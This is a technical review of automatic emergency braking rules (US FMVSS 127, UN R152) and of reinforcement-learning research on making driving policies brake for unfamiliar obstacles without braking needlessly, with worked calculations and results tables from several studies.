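The test with the child resembles the occlusion example. When the parked cars are as close to the lane as the standard allows, the child needs about 1.6 seconds to walk from behind them to the middle of the car's path. At 50 km/h, the car covers 22 metres in that time. With a delay of half a second, the car must brake at about 6.4 m/s² to stop short of the child.

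The limit on false activation is 0.25 g, or about 2.5 m/s². This allows a graded response, because a system can slow down gently for a steel plate and still pass. But two staged scenes can't measure how often a car brakes needlessly in normal traffic, and the standard sets no limit on that rate, so a system that braked for nothing every 1,000 km could pass. The test conditions also exclude rain and roads with overhead signs or bridges, which are plausible causes of false detections.

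The eCFR text defines emergency braking as a response to vehicles, objects and road users, but the tests that check for missed hazards by requiring a stop use only cars and pedestrians. A car could therefore pass them all and still fail to brake for a fallen tree.

### The dispute over the US rule

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the standard in May 2024. Carmakers argued that it would cause more false positives (Boigon, 2024, *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives*). Their argument is plausible because avoiding contact at higher speeds requires earlier decisions. With braking at 7 m/s², a car at 50 km/h can wait until one second before a collision, but a car at 80 km/h must brake at least 1.6 seconds before. That early, it may be harder to tell whether the driver is about to steer round the obstacle. Better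 sensors could offset this, so the rule won't necessarily cause more false positives.

In November 2024, NHTSA corrected an error in the test with the hidden child, clarified the rules on warnings and rejected the carmakers' other requests (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, then asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. By April 2026, the litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure when and in what form the rule would apply, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

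On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, calls this an extension, but the change is not final, and the public has 60 days to comment once the proposal is published. In earlier preliminary tests, the systems in 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light.

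*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the change "an unnecessary delay". The group found it especially puzzling because the same department is speeding up the deployment of autonomous vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking.

The test results explain why carmakers might need more time to avoid missed hazards, but they don't show that the rule would increase needless braking. NHTSA is asking for data on false positives and the dangers of unexpected braking.

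### UN rules and the evidence on needless braking

Many other countries follow United Nations regulations. According to Regulation 152, the UN rule for cars, an automatic braking system can't perform equally well in all conditions. The text reproduced by MarkLines, an automotive information service, also includes a clause that false braking should not be so frequent that it encourages drivers to switch the system off. The rule for heavy vehicles, published on the EU's legal website EUR-Lex, has the same clause and lets the driver override the system by steering or pressing the accelerator hard.

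Needless braking can lead drivers to switch the system off, which reduces the number of crashes it prevents. Suppose a low threshold for braking would prevent 100 crashes a year across a fleet and a higher one would prevent 80. If the extra needless braking leads 30% of drivers to switch the system off, the low threshold prevents only about 70, fewer than with the higher threshold. The US standard addresses this by forbidding manufacturers to provide an off switch except in a few cases, such as towing, so drivers keep the protection but also have to live with any needless braking.

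Regulation 152 also includes tests for false reactions. Regulators based them on the rule for heavy vehicles on main roads without checking that they suited cars in cities, according to a summary of a Japanese proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. A later amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020), revised how these tests assess a system.

False braking was still a concern in September 2025, when France told a UN working group that its market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports, amid media coverage of the problem and after a fatal crash in Paris. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), the international carmakers' association replied that drivers can cancel unwanted braking with the accelerator, and that the car in the Paris crash had been travelling at 140 km/h in a city. The working group put the reliability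 of emergency braking on its agenda again in January 2026, after a French workshop on the subject, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Emergency Braking and Lane Departure Warning Systems*.

Hundreds of reports are enough to justify an investigation, but not to estimate $F$ or choose a threshold. Drivers may not report mild braking, and they may report a correct stop as needless if they never saw the hazard. To compare systems, regulators would need to know how far the cars had driven, how hard they braked, what was on the road and whether anyone hit them from behind.

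## Why do trained policies fail to stop for unfamiliar obstacles, and what makes them stop?

To weigh needless braking against missing a hazard, a system needs the probability that the hazard is real and an estimate of the harm. A policy trained by RL usually calculates neither and responds based on patterns learned in training. If a mattress is lying on a motorway and no simulated drive contained one, the car's response depends on how the network generalises from vehicles, kerbs and empty road.

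### Four causes

A car might hit the mattress for any of four reasons, and a better reward is the main remedy for only one of them.

| Cause | What happens | Would a better reward help? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward omits the outcome | The formula penalises hitting vehicles and pedestrians but not debris | Yes, if training also includes debris |
| Training never triggered the penalty | The formula penalises hitting anything, but no simulated drive contained debris | No, training needs different scenes |
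| The value estimate extrapolates wrongly | The network overestimates the return from driving on | Not reliably |
| Perception drops or misreads the object | The software reports an empty lane or a plastic bag | No |

The reward formula affects the policy only during training, and a larger crash penalty gives the policy no examples of how to respond to debris that the simulator leaves out. The policy may learn to keep further away from vehicles, and some of that caution may carry over to debris, but the designer can't rely on this.

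Missing experience doesn't always lead to a crash, because a network may generalise well. Many algorithms train a value function, $Q(s,a)$, which predicts the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. It outputs a value for every situation, including those far outside its training. If the value for driving on is higher than for braking, the car drives on. A second network trained on the same drives could rank the two actions the other way round.

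Developers can separate most of these causes by recreating the scene in simulation. If driving over the mattress doesn't lower the reward, the reward formula has no penalty for it. If it does, they can check the training records for similar objects and compare the predicted return with the actual one to detect a bad extrapolation. They need to check perception separately, by reviewing what the software reported at the time. In the Uber crash in Tempe, for example, the software kept changing its classification of the woman with the bicycle, and no reward term could have corrected that.

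### Obstacles that appeared only in ditches

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) built a small driving world that leaves out the problem of perception. The car drives along a grid with two road lanes and a ditch on each side. It can see two spaces ahead but travel three spaces per step, so at top speed it can hit an obstacle it hasn't seen. Braking reduces its speed by one space per step and takes effect only in the next step. A cautious car therefore has to slow down before an obstacle comes into view.

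The car earns 1 point for each space it moves forward and loses 2 for each ditch space it crosses. When it drives over an obstacle, it loses points equal to twice its speed. At speed $v$ on the road, the car earns $v$ points for a clear step and $v - 2v = -v$ for a step over an obstacle.

In the training world, obstacles appear only in the ditches. In the test world, they can also appear on the road. The team listed every possible step in the training world with its reward, and trained neural networks to predict the reward from these examples. At least two formulas fit the examples perfectly:

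$$r_A = v - 2d - 2v\,o, \qquad r_B = v - 2d - 2v\,o\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{ditch}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of ditch spaces crossed, and $o$ is 1 if the car hits an obstacle and 0 otherwise. Formula A penalises hitting any obstacle, while formula B penalises a hit only if the obstacle is in a ditch. For hitting an obstacle on the road, A gives $-v$ and B gives $+v$.

Real networks won't match either formula exactly, but the two extremes show what happens when a planner averages their predictions. If a share $u$ of the networks resembles A and the rest resemble B, the average reward for driving over an obstacle on the road is

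$$u(-v) + (1-u)\,v = (1-2u)\,v$$

If fewer than half the networks resemble A, this average is positive and grows with speed, so the best plan is to drive over the obstacle as fast as possible. In the experiment, policies that planned with the average reward almost always drove at full speed. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that training clearly rewarded fast driving on the road but gave no clear signal that obstacles there are bad.

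The written reward penalised every obstacle. The failure came from the examples, which didn't show whether the penalty applied on the road. The formula is still lenient by the parked-car test, because a car moving at constant speed outscores a parked one if it hits something in fewer than half of its steps.

### Planning against the worst reward models

To make the car more cautious, the team trained 2,000 reward networks, each with a different random starting point and the examples in a different order. The planner then improved its policy over 100 rounds, each with four steps:

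1. Draw $N$ of the networks, here 20.
2. Calculate the current policy's return under each one.
3. Keep the $k$ networks that give the lowest returns and average their rewards.
4. Shift the policy towards actions that would have done better under that average, taking earlier rounds into account.

A simplified example shows the effect of $k$. Suppose 6 of the 20 networks resemble formula A, the other 14 resemble formula B, and the planner evaluates a single step over an obstacle on the road. The table gives the average reward from the $k$ worst networks.

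| $k$ | Speed 3 | Speed 1 | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.2 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 15 | +0.6 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

Driving over the obstacle at full speed scores highest when $k$ is 15 or 20, while stopping scores highest when $k$ is 10 or 1. When $k$ is 1, even a small minority of cautious networks can matter. If only 5% of the 2,000 networks resembled formula A, a random draw of 20 would include at least one of them about 64% of the time.

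The experiment showed the same tendency. With $N$ fixed at 20, policies trained with a lower $k$ drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds.

The method resembles CVaR, but it guards against unfavourable reward models instead of unlucky drives. Ordinary CVaR wouldn't help here, because a single reward model that wrongly gives 3 points for hitting an obstacle does so on lucky and unlucky drives alike.

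The networks must disagree about the danger and agree about the safe option. Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. Naming the digit correctly earned 1 point, and an eleventh action, equivalent to asking for help, always earned 0.25. When the system was then shown pictures of clothing, it asked for help less than 2% of the time with a single network. Planning against the worst of 20 networks raised this to 89% when the planner handled each picture separately, but only to 29% when it made one plan for all the pictures.

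This gap probably arises because the worst network differs from picture to picture, so averaging over many pictures reduces the caution. A car might likewise respond more cautiously if it planned for the scene ahead instead of for all roads at once.

In a version with slightly noisy rewards, the team also cut the training set to 1% of the digit images. Lowering $k$ then stopped making the system more cautious, because the networks hadn't learned that asking for help always gave the same reward. A driving policy would similarly need enough experience of slowing and stopping to predict the outcomes of those actions with confidence.

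Caution also reduced performance on familiar images. With 10% of the training images, planning against the worst of 20 networks for each image cut correct answers on ordinary digits from 98.7% to 88.8%. The system asked for help with 9.1% of these digits.

The method is far from ready for a real car. It stores a separate entry for every state, calculates returns exactly, and assumes complete knowledge of how the world responds to each action. On a snowy road, the effect of braking may be as uncertain as the harm of a collision, and the method accounts only for uncertainty about harm. Training the 2,000 networks took about 833 hours of processor time, even for this tiny grid. The networks also received a map marking every obstacle, so the experiment didn't test what happens when perception misses one.

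### A truck that braked too late

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, tested a similar idea in a more realistic simulator. They trained a policy to drive a 16-metre truck at up to 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a three-lane motorway with 25 cars. The policy made one decision per second.

The truck earned up to 1 point per second, with more for higher speeds. It lost 10 points if it collided or left the road, and the drive ended. It also lost 10 points for following another vehicle by less than 2.5 seconds or forcing one to brake hard, and 1 point for each lane change.

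The standard policy used a single value network and chose the action with the highest predicted return. It rarely crashed on ordinary test drives. The team then placed a stationary vehicle 300 metres ahead in the truck's lane, with slower cars blocking the lane beside it. In training, the other vehicles had always travelled at 15 to 35 m/s. The truck braked, but too late to avoid a collision.

A rough calculation shows how braking that is sensible in training could fail for a stationary vehicle. When the truck, travelling at 25 m/s, catches up with a car travelling at 15 m/s, it can match the car's speed by braking gently at 1 m/s² while the gap shrinks by 50 metres. It then needs a gap of 37.5 metres to stay 2.5 seconds behind, so it can start braking about 88 metres away. If it braked at the same distance and rate for a stationary vehicle, it would hit that vehicle at about 21 m/s.

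Hard braking at 4 m/s² would stop the truck in 78 metres. After starting to brake at 88 metres, it would have less than half a second to switch to hard braking, but it makes only one decision per second. The trained policy may have braked differently, but the example shows why training in slow traffic may not prepare it for stopped traffic.

The truck lacked experience that would have shown how early to start braking. The reward was probably not the main problem, because it already favored stopping. A crash lost 10 points and all the reward from the rest of the drive.

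### Braking when ten networks disagree

Hoel and colleagues compared this policy with an ensemble, a group of ten value networks that each estimated the return from every action. Each network learned from a different random half of the experience, and its estimate had two parts:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + 50\,p_k(s,a)$$

Training adjusts $f_k$ but leaves $p_k$, a random network, unchanged. In familiar situations, $f_k$ learns to compensate for $p_k$, so the ten estimates end up close together. In unfamiliar ones, $f_k$ hasn't learned to do this, so the estimates tend to spread out.

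The team measured uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the ten estimates by their mean. If the mean is 90 and the standard deviation is 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.01. After about 4 million training steps, the uncertainty of the chosen action settled near 0.01 on ordinary test drives, so the team set the limit at 0.02.

The truck takes the action with the highest mean estimate among those below the limit. If every action is above the limit, it stays in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s².

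While the truck was still far from the stationary vehicle, the ensemble's mean estimate also favoured maintaining speed, which would have caused a crash. Once the vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range, the uncertainty rose above the limit and the truck braked hard, with ample room to stop. The uncertainty limit and the fallback prevented the crash, although the ensemble's preferred action was still wrong.

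The fallback isn't always necessary. In another test, a car approached from behind at 55 m/s in the truck's target lane. The standard policy changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble also rated changing lanes highest, but its uncertainty about that action was above 0.025. Its uncertainty about staying in the lane and braking gently was about 0.015, so the truck did that until the car had passed.

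These scenes show that the method can work, but not how often it would brake unnecessarily, because the team left the limit switched off during the ordinary test drives. If 1 in 1,000 ordinary decisions exceeded the limit, the truck would brake hard about every 17 minutes.

The limit also depends on how the designer writes the reward. With a discount of 0.99, deducting a further 0.9 points at every step would lower a mean estimate of 90 to about zero. Dividing by a number near zero would make the uncertainty very large, although the ranking of drives without crashes would stay the same. A team that changed the reward would therefore need to set the limit again.

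### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer can also forget to include an outcome in the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as a complete definition.

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer tests the reward on maps with grass and dirt, and never thinks about lava. The real world contains lava, which the reward doesn't penalise, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it.

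The method assumes that the designer chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training world. Let $w^*$ be the weights the designer intended and $\tilde w$ the weights in the written reward. Let $\tilde\phi$ count how much of each feature, such as grass, the robot meets on average when it follows $\tilde w$ in training. The probability that the designer writes $\tilde w$ is then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\big)$$

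where $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible intention:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

$P(w^*)$ is the probability before seeing the written reward, and $Z(w^*)$ adds up the exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written.

For example, suppose the designer could write only "avoid grass" or "ignore grass". In training, the robot crosses no grass squares under "avoid grass" and four under "ignore grass". The intended weight on grass is either −1 or +1, with equal probability, and $\beta$ is 1. A designer who intended −1 would write "avoid grass" with probability $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98%, while one who intended +1 would write it with probability 2%. Given "avoid grass", the robot therefore assigns a 98% probability to grass being bad.

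In the same calculation, the designer's choice does not change the probabilities for lava, because the robot crosses no lava in training under either reward.

This uncertainty makes no difference if the robot plans for the average case. Suppose the weight on lava could be −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, and going round it takes four extra steps that lose 1 point each. The average weight on lava is zero, so the robot drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it sample several possible sets of weights and choose the path $\xi$ with the best worst case:

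$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \min_w \; w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

Driving through the lava now scores −10 and the detour scores −4, so the robot goes round.

A car could treat debris in the same way. If the reward penalises collisions only with vehicles and pedestrians, and the training roads contained no debris, the reward might omit debris because it is harmless or because the designer forgot about it. A cautious planner allows for the possibility that the designer forgot.

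### What counts as the safe choice?

A planner that optimizes for the worst case must choose which option to treat as certain, meaning that it gets the same score under all the sampled weights. This choice doesn't matter when planning for the average, because adding the same amount to every option's score doesn't change which option has the best average. If standing still always scores exactly zero, the planner effectively treats stopping as risk-free and stops unless some other action scores above zero under all the sampled weights.

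Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points for the reward. Setting the reward at the starting position to zero makes the robot tend to stay there when it is very uncertain. Using the robot's average behaviour in training as the reference worked best in their tests. With that reference, a car on a motorway could follow the traffic past something strange instead of stopping beside it.

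In one experiment, a robot trained on maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass was tested on maps with 5% lava. It avoided the lava reliably when it had an exact label for each terrain, and largely avoided it when it had only 50 raw measurements per square and no label for lava.

The method worked much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and the target. The classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target. A car has the same problem if its perception software reports a mattress as empty road, because the planner gets no signal that anything is uncertain.

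Even with good perception, the robot avoids harmless or helpful unfamiliar things as well as dangerous ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids a pot of gold. A car might brake for a patch of coloured paint. The method also assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of known measurements, and inferring the weights requires solving a planning problem many times.

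One suggestion is to ask the designer about uncertain cases. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, tested a version of this that collects several new environments and asks the designer which of a few candidate rewards produces the best behaviour in each. When the test introduced new features in stages, the system reached the best possible performance after about 40 updates. While the system was uncertain, however, its cautious planner often chose safe routes with little reward and sometimes stayed near its starting point, which Liampas calls "blindness to success".

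A program with access to the correct reward answered the questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would answer them. The approach suits updates between drives, since there is no time to get an answer when a car is approaching a mattress.

### Adding hazards to training

The most direct remedy for missing experience is to put more hazards in the simulator. In the grid world, even one example of an obstacle on the road would have contradicted formula B.

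*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) started with nine-second recordings of real traffic and used a generator to change another vehicle's path so that it endangered the policy's car. Some of the generated crashes were unavoidable. If every action ends in a crash, the policy can't learn which action was better, and may learn only that driving there scores badly.

To reduce the number of unsolvable scenes, the team ran a rule-based driver through the scenes with exact knowledge of where the other vehicles would go, and trained the generator to prefer hazards that this driver could survive. The share of unsolvable scenes fell from 4.0% to 0.1%. Another network predicted how likely the current policy was to succeed in each scene, and the team trained the policy on more of the scenes where it was likely to fail.

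| Training scenes | Crashes, normal traffic | Route completed, normal traffic | Crashes, hazardous traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% |
| Unrestricted hazards | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% |
| Solvable hazards | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% |
| Solvable hazards, selected by predicted failure | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% |

Mei and colleagues warn that unsolvable hazards make policies too cautious. Their results don't clearly show this, because training with unrestricted hazards slightly increased route completion compared with recorded traffic alone. Training with solvable hazards increased it further, although some differences between neighbouring rows of the results table are no larger than the variation between training runs. The final policy also crashed in about one in eight normal scenes, so a much safer policy might not improve as much.

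The hazards in these tests were moving vehicles. Hu and colleagues also generate hazards that target the current policy's weaknesses by changing the speed and timing of other road users and the car's own starting state. Both methods vary the behaviour of familiar kinds of object. To prepare a policy for a mattress, a simulator would also need to place stationary objects of many shapes and sizes on the road. Even then, the policy would have to generalise to shapes the designers hadn't included.

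### Learning from the moment things went wrong

Developers can use real drives to find hazards missing from training. In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,843 cases from Beijing and Guangzhou in which a robotaxi's safety driver took over. They rebuilt some of these cases in the CARLA simulator, including 100 in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road and 100 in which an overtaking vehicle cut in.

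Their system first looks for the moment when another road user began to behave unusually. A network trained on the policy's past experience predicts 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second ahead. If the actual position has a probability below 0.01%, the system marks the behaviour as out of distribution. It then retrains the policy on variations of the scene based on that moment.

The team retrained the policy on fewer than 5% of the cases of each type and tested it on the full range. The table compares three ways of retraining. The figures for stuck cars are the total minus collisions and successful drives.

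| Retraining | Pedestrian or cyclist: collided | Stuck | Passed | Cut-in: collided | Stuck | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the recording | 45% | 0% | 55% | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| Vary it from a random moment | 12% | 39% | 49% | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Vary it from the detected moment | 0% | 18% | 82% | 6% | 13% | 81% |

Starting from a random moment reduced collisions with pedestrians and cyclists but left the car stuck in 39% of the tests that included them. The random start may have taught the policy to stop for people who were behaving normally. Finding the right moment reduced both collisions and needless stops, but the car still got stuck in 18% of those tests.

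Zhou and colleagues also placed rubbish in the car's path and made the perception system ignore it. A simulated safety driver who could see the rubbish stopped the car. In 568 of 600 frames, their system correctly found no fault in the policy and would have left those cases out of retraining. This is the closest of these tests to the mattress on the motorway. The remedy there is better perception, because retraining can't teach the policy to respond to an object missing from its input.

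### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

A monitor that triggers braking whenever the scene is unfamiliar will often do so unnecessarily. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. Changing the pole's weight produced movements unlike those in training, but the controller usually kept the pole upright.

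In the robotaxi study, Zhou and colleagues checked 2,400 frames of normal driving, and their system wrongly found unusual behaviour in 179 of them (7.5%). Ignoring everything more than 20 metres away cut this to 7 frames. Even at that lower rate, a car that used this check twice a second to trigger braking would have a false alarm about every three minutes. A car at 50 km/h also needs about 23 metres to stop, so with a 20-metre limit it would detect some obstacles too late. The team designed the system to analyse recordings, where false alarms and late detection matter less.

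Lin and colleagues' monitor predicts danger directly. It estimates where the car will be over the next five steps, finds its closest approach to any obstacle, and subtracts the required clearance. If a small car is predicted to pass 0.5 metres from a wall and needs 0.3 metres of clearance, it has 0.2 metres to spare. If the safety margin based on recent errors is 0.25 metres, the monitor raises an alarm.

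The monitor adjusts this margin as it goes along. It aims for a margin that is too small in a share $\delta$ of predictions, here 10%, and updates a working value of that share after each step:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + 0.005\,(\delta - e_t)$$

$e_t$ is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise. A margin that was too small lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0045, which makes the next margin wider. An adequate margin raises $\delta_t$ by 0.0005. Nine adequate margins offset one that was too small, so in the long run about 10% of margins are too small, even in unfamiliar conditions.

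The team tested the monitor on a simulated small car in a square of hallways. When 5 of the car's 21 lidar rays were missing, a monitor without a margin predicted 48% of the safety violations, and one with a fixed margin predicted 56%. Adaptive margins can cause more false alarms, so the team also retrained the monitor's prediction network on its largest errors. Combining adaptive margins with retraining caught more violations than the alternatives in nearly all the tests and limited the increase in false alarms.

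The 10% target is an average over a long drive, so a monitor could meet it and still be wrong just before a crash. The monitor in these tests was also given the exact position of every obstacle, so it offers no protection against an object that perception misses.

### When stopping is the danger

A fallback that always brakes assumes that stopping is safe. The braking threshold of about 0.1% in the previous section assumed that hitting a real obstacle does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless stop. If traffic is approaching fast from behind on a motorway, a needless stop could do 100 times as much harm as that section assumed, which would raise the threshold to about 9%. On a level crossing, driving on may be safer even if the scene ahead is unfamiliar. An uncertainty limit of 0.02 does not account for how dangerous it would be to stop.

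In the truck experiment, hard braking prevented a collision with the stationary vehicle, but the test didn't measure the danger to traffic behind. After a false alarm, the fallback could also leave the truck stopped on the motorway until another system or a person intervened. The truck had little reason to stop there in training, so standing still may itself keep the uncertainty above the limit.

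Hoel and colleagues suggest passing a continuous measure of confidence to a more advanced safety system:

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\text{safe}} - c_{\min}}$$

Here $c$ is the current uncertainty, $c_{\min}$ its lowest normal value and $c_{\text{safe}}$ the limit. With a lowest value of 0.01 and a limit of 0.02, an uncertainty of 0.015 gives a confidence of 0.5. The truck could slow gently then and brake hard only if the confidence fell to zero.

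A gradual response works only if the truck detects the obstacle from far enough away. Suppose it detects an obstacle 200 metres ahead, eases off at 1 m/s² for five seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s². It stops about 37 metres short of the obstacle. If it first detects the obstacle at 150 metres and responds the same way, it hits the obstacle at 36 km/h.

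## Can the reward be learned from people or from other models?

The objectives so far depend on numbers that a designer picks, such as the penalties for crashing and for waiting. Human drivers trade speed against risk, so a designer could instead infer those numbers from their behaviour or ask people to judge drives. Another model could also supply the reward.

### Inferring the weights from choices

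Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that best explains recorded behaviour. A common version assumes that people choose drives with a higher return more often, but not always:

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{R(\xi')}}$$

Here $\xi$ is the drive a person chose, $R$ is its return, and the sum covers every drive the person could have chosen. Inverse Reward Design, from the previous section, applies the same idea to the designer's choice of reward.

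For example, suppose pulling out at one junction saves 4 seconds and adds a crash risk of 1 in a million, and 73% of drivers do it. At another junction, the saving is the same but the risk is 3 in a million, and 27% do it. If only time and crashes matter, the weights that fit these choices are 0.5 points per second and 1 million points per crash. These drivers act as if a crash were as bad as 23 days of delay, or about $11,000 at the $20 an hour used earlier.

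Drivers act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. If they think the gaps they accept in traffic are ten times safer than they are, they care about crashes ten times as much as weights inferred from the actual risk would suggest. The recordings would look the same if the drivers judged the risk correctly and cared less about crashes. A policy that combined the inferred weights with accurate risk estimates would therefore repeat the drivers' mistake as if it were a preference.

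Preference learning asks people which of two drives, $A$ or $B$, they prefer, and fits a reward to the answers:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

With two options, this is the same equation as before. The advantage is that the drives can come from a simulator, so people can compare emergencies that no recording contains. But a clip doesn't show how likely its outcome was. If a car pulls out with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash and doesn't crash, raters may prefer it to the slower car that waited.

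Waymo's Rater Feedback Score uses human ratings more directly. *NTR* (2026) explains that raters score trajectories for a scene from 0 to 10, and a new plan gets the score of the closest one. If the plan is too far from that trajectory, the score decays towards a floor of 4. *NoRD* (2026) uses this score as an RL reward, with three rated trajectories per scene, and rescales it so that 10 becomes 1 and anything up to 4 becomes 0. A good evasive manoeuvre that resembles none of the three can therefore get zero reward, the same as a plan that matches a trajectory rated 1.

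### Why ordinary recordings say little about emergencies

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used over 100,000 miles (160,000 km) of driving in San Francisco. At the crash rate of drivers in their fifties, that distance has about a 27% chance of including at least one police-reported crash. The driving data also contains few near misses, because good drivers slow down early. A recording of a driver keeping well back from a lorry doesn't show what that driver would do if a lorry suddenly appeared 15 metres ahead.

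Inverse RL can't determine the crash weight from recordings of clear-cut choices. If every driver brakes for a stationary queue, a crash weight of 100 fits the recordings about as well as one of 100 million. To tell them apart, the designer needs recordings of choices in which a tiny crash risk nearly balances a small gain, and has to know how large those risks were.

Lu and colleagues measured how much harder rare situations are for a policy that only copies recorded driving. They trained a classifier to predict which ten-second segments would lead to a collision or near miss if a planner drove them again. The copying policy crashed or left the road in 4.35% of all test segments, but in 9.74% of the hardest 1%.

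### Adding a safety reward to imitation

Their remedy was to train for both objectives at once:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

The second part, the imitation term, grows as the policy gives more probability to what the human did, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The reward $R$ covers only safety. The car loses up to 1 point per step for coming within a metre of another vehicle, and up to 2 points for approaching or crossing the edge of the road. A car parked in a clear space gets the highest possible reward, so only the imitation term makes it drive.

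The table compares policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments. In closed-loop imitation, the policy drives in simulation while it learns to match the recordings.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

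The combination failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation in the hardest segments. Over all segments, it did slightly worse and covered less distance. Lu and colleagues found that a small progress reward recovered much of the lost distance without making the policy much less safe, while a large one made the policy worse.

The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, which probably raised the combined policy's failure count. In 15 of the 40 combined-policy failures that the team examined, another vehicle hit the car after the car had departed from the recorded drive. The same happened in 6 of 40 failures for closed-loop imitation.

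### Adding a little human data to self-play

Cornelisse and colleagues reversed the proportions. Nearly all of their policy's experience came from self-play, with the reward described earlier: +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first trained a small network $\tau$ to copy human driving. During self-play, they then penalised the policy $\pi$ for departing from it:

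$$\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi) = \lambda \sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}$$

Suppose the human model brakes with a probability of 90% and otherwise drives on. Before multiplying by $\lambda$, the penalty is zero if the policy also brakes 90% of the time, 0.37 if it brakes half the time, and 1.76 if it brakes 10% of the time.

The table shows the results among replayed human drivers. SMART is the imitation model from the BehaviorBench comparison, here with further closed-loop training.

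| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with human model | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human model | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with human model | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data was enough for most of the reduction in collisions. But the policies with a human model left the road about twice as often as those without one. With three hours of data, the combined rate of collisions and road departures fell from 2.7% to 1.8%, a smaller improvement than in collisions alone.

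The human model also slowed the cars down, raising the average drive time from 3.8 to 6.4 seconds. Drives were shorter without it because discounting makes an early arrival worth more. On 200 especially difficult scenarios, the policies with a human model still caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases. Thirty minutes of ordinary driving contains few or no emergencies, so the policy must learn to handle them mainly from self-play and the −1 penalty.

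*SPACeR* rewards each action with $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a larger model of human traffic, so actions that people are likely to take score higher. It also adds a penalty like the one above but with the two policies swapped, so that it falls most heavily on actions that people rarely take. It deducts 0.75 points each for colliding and for leaving the road.

On a benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, the method scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. The penalty was mostly responsible for this result. With it in place, the team could remove the reward for reaching the goal without making the driving less realistic.

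Resembling human traffic isn't the same as driving safely, as *SPACeR* shows with examples. One simulated car drove straight on where the recorded car had turned into a car park, and it got a low score for map-following even though it stayed on the road. If sensor noise makes a recorded car appear to hit something, a policy scores better by repeating the apparent collision.

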